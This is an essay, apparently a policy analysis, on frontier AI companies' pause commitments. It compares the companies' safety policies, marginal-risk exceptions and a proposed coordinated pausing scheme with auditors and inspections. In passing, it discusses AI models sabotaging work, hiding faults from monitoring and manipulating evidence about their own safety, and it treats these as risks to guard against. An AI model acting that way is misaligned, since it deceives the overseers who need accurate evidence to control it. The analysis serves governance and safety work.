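The models differ on whether a leader's withdrawal can raise the risk, largely because their assumptions about precautions differ. In Armstrong's model, teams can cut precautions to go faster. Gan holds the companies' safety effort constant, and Roussel and colleagues hold the danger of racing constant. To see which assumption is closer to the truth, an evaluator could check whether, after a competitor stops, rivals shorten their tests, release AI systems with more known faults or move staff out of safety work.

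Other measurements would help to fill in the numbers that the models assume.

| What to measure | When a lone pause helps more |
|---|---|
| Each company's share of the total danger | The company that stops causes much of it |
| Rivals' spending of computing power on capability research, before and after the pause | It falls or stays the same |
| How much of the rivals' progress comes from copying | They copy a lot and can do little by themselves |
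| Customers and revenue that a company loses for each month it is late | The loss is small and temporary |
| Safety progress during the pause, and how much of it rivals adopt | Progress is quick and rivals use the results |

An evaluator could measure computing power and use a company's accounts to estimate roughly what it loses by releasing a model late. Copying is harder to detect, because two companies may find the same method independently. The evaluator could check whether rivals' progress slows in the months after the leader stops releasing models and publishing research, though the rivals may still be using what they learned earlier.

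Each company's share of the danger is the hardest factor to estimate and may matter most. Companies' own estimates are not much use, so evaluators would need to get similar access to several companies and run the same tests on all of them.

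## What do company policies say about rivals that do not stop?

Anthropic's first two policies promised a pause if safeguards fell behind, but both made an exception for dangerous rivals. GovAI quotes these exceptions in its analysis of the third policy. The 2023 exception applied only in an extreme emergency, such as one in which AI could help stop a reckless developer.

In the second version of its policy, Anthropic made the exception much broader. It might lower its own safeguards if a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it lowered them, it would also put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

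The reasoning behind the exception also changed. The 2023 version let Anthropic build something dangerous to stop something worse. The later version assumed that the danger would exist whatever Anthropic did, so Anthropic's restraint would protect fewer people. A competitor with weaker rules is enough to create that situation, even without an emergency.

Readers could easily miss the exception because it was in a footnote, while the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI points out that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

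### The promise companies made in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024, made no exception for a company whose rivals do not stop. Each signatory, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It would continue to develop and deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds, and would not develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards could achieve this.

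The commitments were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds and assessed its own models. A company could therefore write a policy that loosened its own requirements if a rival was careless. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had such a policy within a year.

Those policies are hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording, which concerns the risk from a company's own model. A careless rival can reduce the marginal risk, which is what the model adds to dangers that already exist, but it does not reduce the risk from the model itself. A company that promised in Seoul to limit the risk from its model changes that promise if it relaxes its safeguards because the marginal risk is small.

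### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI wrote the most explicit marginal-risk clause, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires for that capability. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also

- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
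- acknowledge the change publicly
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it still lets one careless developer lower the standard for everyone. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, three companies with this clause require a level of 8, and a fourth releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 2. The three could all drop to just above 2 and still have stronger safeguards than the fourth.

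Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the careless developer creates a 2% risk of severe harm each year, and four other companies would each add 0.2 percentage points by relaxing their safeguards. Each could reasonably say its own contribution was too small to matter, but together they would raise the risk from 2% to 2.8%.

The strength of this excuse depends on the danger. If anyone can already download an unprotected model that is just as useful for making a weapon, attackers gain little from getting the same help from OpenAI's model. If the rival does not offer its model for download but filters it badly, OpenAI would give attackers a second source of help. The excuse is very weak for loss of control. If two companies each have a 5% chance of losing control of a model, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%. OpenAI's framework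 also covers AI self-improvement, where the company should find it very difficult to meet its own condition about overall risk.

The clause does not help a company that reaches a threshold first, because no rival is there yet. OpenAI could hardly have used it for GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level, unless another developer had already reached that level with weaker protection.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

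Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is less specific. Google argued that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless every developer with equally dangerous models adopts them. It therefore recommended those safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. It did not say how many rivals would have to fall short, or by how much, before it lowered its own protections. It planned to share information with governments if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

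Meta built the comparison with rivals into its thresholds. Under its February 2025 framework, it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios. On a natural reading, a model does not uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model already makes it possible. Meta might then cross no threshold, so it would have no requirement to relax or change to announce. Outsiders would find this much harder to notice than OpenAI's public acknowledgment.

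xAI's release test, which uses restricted questions on biology and chemistry, measures only xAI's own model. The result is the same whatever its competitors do. A fixed test of this kind is easier to check than the other companies' rules, though it covers a much narrower range of dangers.

| Policy | What can change if rivals are less careful | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions | An extreme emergency |
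| Anthropic, second version | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Google may not adopt some safeguards | None stated in detail |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model may no longer count as uniquely dangerous | The same harm is already possible without it |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI may lower its safeguards for that capability | Confirmed rival system, little added risk, public notice, and better protection than the rival |

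### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the promise to keep risks at acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that the danger to society comes from all developers together. If one company paused alone, it said, the least careful developers could set the pace, and the paused company could be less able to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The models in the previous section support this fear only under some assumptions.

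Anthropic wrote in its February announcement that it had expected to use evidence from a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act together. But the evidence was too ambiguous. For example, Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models helped people with biological work, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, the American government had moved towards prioritizing competitiveness and economic growth, and federal discussion of AI safety had made little progress.

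The stronger safeguards were also likely to be much harder to build than those Anthropic already had. Anthropic had met its ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost, but RAND thought the highest of its own security levels would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this because it would have kept the wording of the promise while defeating its purpose.

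Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave another reason, which GovAI summarizes. Under the old policy, if Anthropic admitted that its model had crossed a threshold, it might have had to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop. That gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

Anthropic faced such a decision just before it changed its policy. The old policy set a threshold, AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it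 would like. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

Anthropic may have made the right decision about Opus 4.6, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But the incentive Karnofsky describes would do the most harm when a company makes a subjective judgment about an expensive threshold.

Events in November 2026 fit his argument fairly well. Anthropic declared that it had met its new threshold for automated research, although meeting it no longer obliged the company to stop. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong legal reasons to disclose serious risks. Zinner found the declaration in an amendment to Anthropic's prospectus, but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. We therefore can't tell how much of this candor came from the new policy.

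### What Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) lists in one column what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and in another what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second column unilaterally. Version 3.0 introduced this division.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
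|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Apply such protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to SL4 |
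| AI that could sabotage important work | Report on its abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and on the overall risk | Argue strongly that it will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automated research | Pursue ambitious security projects, record and monitor critical development work, test alignment, and publish reports | Argue strongly that state-backed attackers, insiders and the AI itself are all unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

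Anthropic's plans for itself come closest to its recommendations for the industry on known weapons and sabotage, where it expects to meet those recommendations but does not guarantee it. The gap is widest for new weapons and automated research.

For automated research, Anthropic mostly promises to carry out specific tasks, but it recommends that the industry meet a very demanding standard based on results. Developers would have to restrict even their chief executives, so that no insider could use the company's tools to cause a catastrophe. They would also have to allow for the possibility that AI systems had manipulated the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic could record all its development work and test its models systematically and still be unable to argue that it meets this standard.

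Anthropic does seem to carry out its own plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its filters. The goal was for the system to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty program, and Anthropic compared it with programs run between April and September. This is useful progress against misuse. But Anthropic chose a goal it considered achievable and judged the result itself, and reaching that goal does not meet the stricter standard for new weapons.

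Anthropic has also kept revising the thresholds. In May 2026 it changed the threshold for new weapons. A model now reaches it if its help would let a well-resourced team design and use such a weapon without one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have needed.

### When would Anthropic still delay?

In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated research. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons would not trigger either commitment.

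The first commitment applies if Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic must then be able to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it can't, it will delay until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Suppose Anthropic needs 12 months to finish its safeguards, its nearest rival is six months behind, and Anthropic considers a lead of less than two months insignificant. If the rival keeps going at its usual speed, Anthropic's commitment expires after four months because its lead is nearly gone, with eight months of safety work still to do. Hubinger's version of a pause would instead have Anthropic wait until it can show that continuing is safe.

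Under the other commitment, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as its competitors'. This applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. If even one of them can't, the commitment doesn't apply. If there were five such competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%.

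Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival has weak safeguards. This may well be the usual case, since Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy a competitor's better safeguards if it can at a similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay while doing so.

Uncertainty about competitors matters more under Anthropic's new policy than it did under the old one. Before 2026, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and needed a reason to relax them. OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards if it cannot confirm what a rival has done. Anthropic's new commitments start from weaker requirements, and the company has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It therefore has no duty to stop if it does not know how far along they are.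 Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information and will have to use its best judgment.

Anthropic can still choose to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) made this explicit in April and added that the company would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even when neither commitment applied. Anthropic used this freedom in November to delay its next training run. That month, Amodei (2026) called a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His statement is broader than anything in the policy because it has no condition about rivals, but it is also easier to abandon because it appears only in an essay.

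If Anthropic continues partly because other developers already create similar risks, it must explain this in its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide, but if the argument about other developers plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic doesn't require itself to stay safer than the rival whose behavior it cites.

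### Can anyone hold Anthropic to its new conditions?

GovAI's first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative. It thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have given others a credible warning, which could have pushed them to act. A report that describes the danger as too high and then justifies continuing is unlikely to have the same effect.

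GovAI also thought that Anthropic had lost some people's trust by making the change, and worried that other companies would weaken their own policies and cite Anthropic as an excuse. It argued that if collective action was really the problem, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Anthropic could also have made more commitments that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget or headcount for its safety goals.

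GovAI nevertheless became more positive as it studied the policy. Anthropic could have honored its promise and fallen behind, or left the promise in place and used the exception. GovAI thought using the exception would tempt Anthropic to claim it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. It preferred that Anthropic provide more information and admit that it would probably not pause. Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguards, and no other company gave such a structured explanation of its reasons for going ahead. GovAI also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy.

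That is a reasonable defense of changing the policy, but Anthropic still judges the new conditions itself. It decides whether a model is highly capable, whether its own lead is significant and whether its rivals' safety arguments are strong. It can also change the definitions. In April 2026, the threshold for automated research required progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. From July, progress also had to be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it had seen without such help. If the expected pace is 1 and the fastest extended pace was 1.25, the change raises the threshold from 2 to 2.5.

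Anthropic explained that the threshold was meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, so it did not want to count the threshold as crossed if AI was only making up for a slowdown from other causes and overall progress stayed constant. That reason is sensible, but the new definition took effect on 8 July, and METR later found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the threshold. When the margin is this small, a change in the definition can decide whether the company has any commitment to delay.

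Ajeya Cotra of METR thought in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, according to a post quoted by thezvi. Anthropic agreed within days but based its decision on models it expected to build. It may therefore be about to have a highly capable model, which is a condition of the first commitment, but Zinner notes that the prospectus did not identify the models or say when they would arrive. So outsiders cannot tell whether a commitment to delay now depends only on the size of Anthropic's lead.

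Anthropic requires an outside review if a report covering a highly capable model has important redactions. The reviewer must have no financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers can publish their disagreements, which could embarrass Anthropic, but they can't make the company stop.

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the new policy in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the list that autumn. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" to meet its legal obligations, and that this framework had no binding rules on how Anthropic used models internally. If he is right, the law may not require Anthropic to follow the policy with the more ambitious safety plans.

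Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including its delay of Mythos and its very strict filters on biology. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs were substantial but thought other considerations had forced several of the decisions. The decisions are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they are weaker evidence about whether it would give up its lead.

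Amodei argues for keeping that lead because a careful company in front can pull others towards better practices. He tells new employees to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. But he acknowledges that a company can still influence others to some extent from behind, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that even its own practices are badly inadequate. If he is right about the practices, it matters much less who sets the example. Amodei's concession about influence also weakens the argument against pausing alone, because a company that fell to second place would keep some of it.

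### If every company has an excuse, who stops first?

Suppose three developers each promise to stop if the other two stop. They keep their promises if all three stop, but also if all three continue. Since they are already racing when they make the promises, none of them is required to stop first.

OpenAI's clause avoids this problem, at least on paper. It lets a company relax its safeguards only after a rival has built a dangerous system with weaker ones, so the first company to reach the threshold cannot cite a rival and has to stop. The problem arises when a company may also cite what a rival is about to do, as in Anthropic's second policy. If companies A and B are both a month from the threshold and neither has adequate safeguards, each can cite the other and continue.

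Anthropic's current definition of marginal risk has a similar flaw. It compares the risks from Anthropic's systems with those that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Company A and company B can each see the other's risk as unavoidable, but someone with authority over both could avoid either. The two companies could therefore publish honest reports blaming each other while the public faces a danger they could have prevented together.

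The commitments in Anthropic's appendix do not solve this problem. If nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model safe, no competitor can provide the strong argument that would oblige Anthropic to match it. The commitment for a company in the lead could still apply, but only with clear evidence that every competitor had stopped or would otherwise remain well short of such a model. In practice, Anthropic has promised to stop after everyone else, and if its rivals adopted the same rule, each company would wait for the others to stop first.

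## How would a coordinated pause work?

Companies that are all waiting for one another can escape the deadlock by agreeing beforehand on an event that will stop them all. In the GovAI paper *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a failed test as this event. Under their proposal, when any frontier developer finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in one of its models, it stops, and so do the others working on similar models. The paper was published about two weeks before Hubinger told Wasil that only the company concerned would need to pause.

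In one survey, 93% of 51 experts agreed with the statement that companies building very advanced AI should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The statement did not specify whether one company's discovery should stop the others.

### From a failed test to a restart

Developers first test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett did not say how dangerous those capabilities must be to trigger a pause. They wanted the threshold to be very high because stopping several companies is so disruptive, and they thought the scheme might be suitable only for irreversible harms.

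A developer whose model fails stops training it, including any fine-tuning, and does not release it. It does the same with its similar models and restricts access to any that customers already use. A company can't restrict access to a model once it has published the weights, so participants would have to keep the weights of frontier models private. The developer also stops publishing related research, which could help others build a similar model. Alaga and Schuett were less sure that it should stop the research itself.

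The other developers then receive a notice and take the same measures with their own similar models, because similar models are likely to develop similar abilities. The company whose model failed would probably hold it back anyway, but another company might go on training or selling one much like it.

During the pause, the first developer isolates its model, protects it against theft and tries to find out why it failed. It also tries to make the model safer and adds controls, such as limits on who can use it and on its internet access. The other developers take similar measures where their models need them, and an outside body should probably oversee the work.

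Companies resume once they meet a safety standard. This standard might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. Alaga and Schuett did not specify what it would contain or what makes two models "similar".

### Who decides, and what happens to a company that refuses?

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has authority over the companies.

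| Version | Who tests the models | Who tells the other companies | Who decides when work resumes | What a company risks if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The developer or an outside tester | The developer, by publishing its results | Each company for itself | Bad publicity |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer | The companies together | A contractual penalty |
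| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all the companies | The auditor | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | Fines and other legal measures |

Voluntary pausing needs no contract or law. Developers publish their test results before releasing a model, outside researchers comment on them, and public pressure pushes developers to pause if the results show danger. But a company that expects to earn billions from a model can put up with some bad publicity. Alaga and Schuett considered this the worst of the four versions and saw it as a stopgap.

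An agreement gives each company a legal duty to the others to pause, and an independent arbitrator settles disputes. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could also make pausing a condition of membership. In many countries, though, it is hard to make a company keep such a promise rather than pay a penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is $500 million and a two-month lead is worth $2 billion, the company profits by breaking the agreement. Alaga and Schuett therefore suggested large penalties tied to revenue.

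They thought a single auditor came closest to being both useful and achievable. It would apply the same tests and thresholds everywhere and could check, to some extent, whether a company had stopped. The companies would have to trust it with decisions that could cost them billions of dollars. They might accept this more readily if each could choose its own auditor, but the auditors could then disagree about what counts as dangerous. A company that was behind might also try to trigger a pause so it could catch up.

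Only a legal duty to pause gives elected governments a say. Alaga and Schuett wanted such a duty eventually, but they expected it to take time and worried about lobbying and weak enforcement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace, was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. His objection applies most strongly to voluntary pauses and to agreements in which companies judge one another. A shared auditor is more independent, but the companies still hire it. Agreements among competitors may also break competition law, and according to Lawfare, a coordinated pause is the form of cooperation most likely to raise that concern.

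### An example with three companies

The following example shows one way to fill the gaps in the scheme. Suppose company A's new model fails a safety test for automated AI research. Company B is two months behind, company C is six months behind, and all three have contracts with the same auditor.

On the same day, the auditor notifies B, C, and the government agency that tests advanced models. It tells them which capability it measured and how far A's model exceeded the threshold, but not how A trained the model.

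Alaga and Schuett suggested that similarity might depend on a model's design, size, training data or computing power. These are poor measures here because companies can automate research in different ways. The auditor can instead give every company's models the same research tests and estimate when each project will reach the threshold. A project counts as similar if the auditor expects it to do so within a set period. The length of that period largely determines who gains from the pause. If A needs 12 months to satisfy the auditor, the companies end up as follows.

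| Which projects must stop | When B stops | When C stops | A's lead in month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those at the threshold | Month 2 | Month 6 | None |
| Those within three months of it | Month 0 | Month 3 | 2 months over B, 3 over C |
| Those within six months of it | Month 0 | Month 0 | 2 months over B, 6 over C |

If companies stop only at the threshold, as Hubinger proposed, B and C catch up, and from month 6 three companies hold a dangerous model instead of one. A also has a reason to hide its result. If the rule covers every project within six months, A keeps its whole lead and can report its result honestly without losing ground. But C has to stop work on a model that is still far from dangerous, and A might exaggerate a result to hold its rivals back, a danger Alaga and Schuett recognized.

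Three months seems a reasonable compromise. B never builds a dangerous model, and C can continue for a while. A much shorter period would be risky for this capability, because B and C could reach the threshold sooner than their lag suggests.

All three companies can keep selling finished models that pass the test and continue their safety research. A can use its new model for that research on isolated machines while the auditor watches. Unrelated projects, such as weather forecasting, can also continue. A and B should stop research into better training methods, even though Alaga and Schuett were unsure about stopping research in general. If AI-driven research is the danger, a company that keeps using its models to improve its methods has not really paused. The auditor can't stop researchers from thinking of new methods, but it can limit the computing power that companies use for experiments.

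It is harder to decide what should end the pause. If a model can help people make weapons, a good enough filter removes most of the danger from misuse. But A's model will still be able to do AI research after the pause, and A will want to use it for that. The evidence therefore has to concern A's control over the model and the speed at which A uses it. The auditor might require A to show that

- outside testers can explain why the model became so much better at research, and can roughly predict how its successor will perform
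- A's monitoring catches faults that testers have deliberately made the model hide in its code
- neither intruders nor employees can take the weights
- A's staff have time to check each new model before it helps to build the next.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests a speed limit for AI development. A company would estimate how fast it could safely advance with its current procedures and promise not to go faster, unless this would make it fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. Companies in a coordinated pause should rarely need that exception, because the auditor would hold their main rivals to a limit too.

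B and C would have to meet the same standard before crossing the threshold. It seems better to let each company restart when it meets the standard than to make everyone wait for the slowest. Each company then has a reason to finish its safety work early. Alaga and Schuett expected other developers to want to restart before the one whose model had failed. This is worrying if developers judge their own safety, but much less so if one auditor applies the same standard to all of them.

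### What could go wrong?

The more companies join, the more often a false alarm will stop them all. Suppose each company runs four tests a year, and 2% of tests on harmless models give a false alarm. A company that stops only for its own results has about an 8% chance of stopping needlessly in a given year. If three companies stop for each other's results, the chance is about 22%, and with ten it is about 55%. Repeated false alarms would also make people less willing to believe a real alarm.

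The companies could pause for two weeks while a second tester repeats the test, and extend the pause only if the result holds. If the two testers make mistakes independently, this greatly reduces the chance of a long, needless pause for three companies, to about 0.5% a year. But testers who rely on the same flawed method will make the same mistake, and a second test may wrongly clear a dangerous model.

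Companies outside the scheme are a more serious problem. Alaga and Schuett accepted that a single one might cause severe harm. They thought fears about China were overblown because pauses would be short, American export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies, fearing their own government, had less incentive to build frontier models. The claim about incentives now looks weak, since by 2026 Chinese developers were publishing models only months behind the best American ones on cyber tests.

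Computing power gives governments and suppliers some influence over companies that refuse to join. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. Alaga and Schuett suggested that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and restrict access to their machines. This would work against a company that rents its chips, but not against one with its own data centers. The essay also warns that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power and centralize AI development, and anyone who could cut off a developer's chips would have a lot of power.

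Another objection is that rivals learn from a notice what is possible. Once B knows that A's model can do AI research, it may put more money into reaching the same goal. Alaga and Schuett suggested sending notices through a third party and leaving out commercially sensitive details. In the example, the auditor also compares the projects itself, so B never sees A's work. B still learns that A succeeded, but it might have found out anyway, as Anthropic's rivals did when the company told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold. Letting one auditor hold every company's secrets may be more dangerous, because auditors are unlikely to have security as good as the leading developers'.

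B may also dispute the auditor's estimate by arguing that its methods are different, or that it is four months from the threshold instead of two. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, the auditor may be unable to tell a lag of two months from one of four. The auditor could stop doubtful projects first and let them resume if the company shows that its model is well below the threshold. This is hard on a company whose project turns out to be harmless, but if the auditor had to prove similarity before stopping anyone, every company would have a reason to claim that its model was different.

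The end of the pause may be the most dangerous time. Alaga and Schuett warned that companies could keep improving their methods during a pause and then apply all the improvements at once. When Anthropic delayed its next training run in November 2026, it still let small-scale research continue, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would also have more chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, which makes research at a given level of capability twice as fast after a year. B, which was two months from the threshold, would then reach it about one month after a 12-month pause ended. A restart therefore needs limits too, such as a cap on the size of the first training runs and more frequent tests.

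Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% if two countries race. A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers it to 29% if only the leader stops and to 27% if both do. The main advantage of a joint pause is that it can last longer without letting the follower overtake, and a 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7%. But these figures all assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower instead finishes its own AI with its weaker safety research, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is 79%. So even a long pause can leave a great deal of danger unless the follower also has to meet better safety standards afterward.

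### How would anyone know that the others had stopped?

An auditor has to check that the model it tested is the one the company is using. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders audited, for example, differed from the one OpenAI released. Alaga and Schuett suggested computing a digital fingerprint of the tested model's weights and having the provider of the computing power check that the model in use has the same one. The auditor could also compare the two models' answers to a secret set of questions.

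An undeclared project is harder to find. Employees can report it if they have a safe way to do so, and outside evaluators who work inside the company are more likely to notice it than visitors are. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give such evaluators access like an employee's. According to thezvi, the companies have let evaluators in but have not fully kept this promise, partly to protect their intellectual property.

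Countries would need inspections on a much larger scale. Under one plan that Gan discusses, the United States and China would declare their computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Training could take place only in audited clusters.

Gan's main finding is that such inspections have to become faster as the pause goes on. Suppose two countries stop capability research, with the follower six months behind. The gap between their models stays fixed, but both countries keep installing chips, so the later the follower starts cheating, the more computing power it has to cheat with. If it started at the beginning of the pause, it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would catch it in time at the start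 of the pause but not a year later.

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. In Gan's example, each country values a lasting pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If getting caught leads back to an open race, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32%, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

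As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep the same chance of discovery, which raises costs. On Gan's figures, after 18.9 months the necessary inspections cost more than each country gains from the pause. Halving the cost extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower also commits to doing as much safety research as the leader, the limit moves to 25.5 months.

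Gan chose these values for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. The more convincing result is that inspections must get faster each year of a long pause if chips keep accumulating. A limit on new chips would presumably slow that increase. Companies could face an even harder problem because they are often more evenly matched than the countries in the example. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But evaluators can work inside a company every day, which would be much harder to arrange in a rival country.

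### Do the proposals of 2026 amount to a pause?

The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* asks only that the American government support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to stop or slow down yet, and it does not commit any company to anything. Fortune (2026) describes the tools as meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also read the statement as a case for building the option to slow down. The work it requests might help provide the tests, notices and inspections that Alaga and Schuett's scheme needs, but the statement does not propose the pause itself.

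Some signatories wanted to go further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Another thought the effort had to be international and warned that a poor effort could make things worse.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September by calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. His essay proposes three steps.

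| Step | What it asks for | Would anyone have to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents | No |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress | Possibly, if a company reached a limit or fell short of a standard |
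| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously | Only if the governments agreed on it |

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to the evaluators and asked governments to require them at other frontier companies. Limits on progress would need cooperation across the industry and, in some cases, government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying companies should work together voluntarily on standards in the meantime, because laws take time.

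These steps would not amount to a coordinated pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He came closest to Alaga and Schuett's position when he urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. Like them, he treated one company's failure as a warning about the others, but he did not conclude that the others should stop.

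"Pacing" can cover many policies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AIs above a given level of capability. This definition includes both a delay of a few weeks and a pause of several years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, came closer to describing a pause with a condition for ending it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established".

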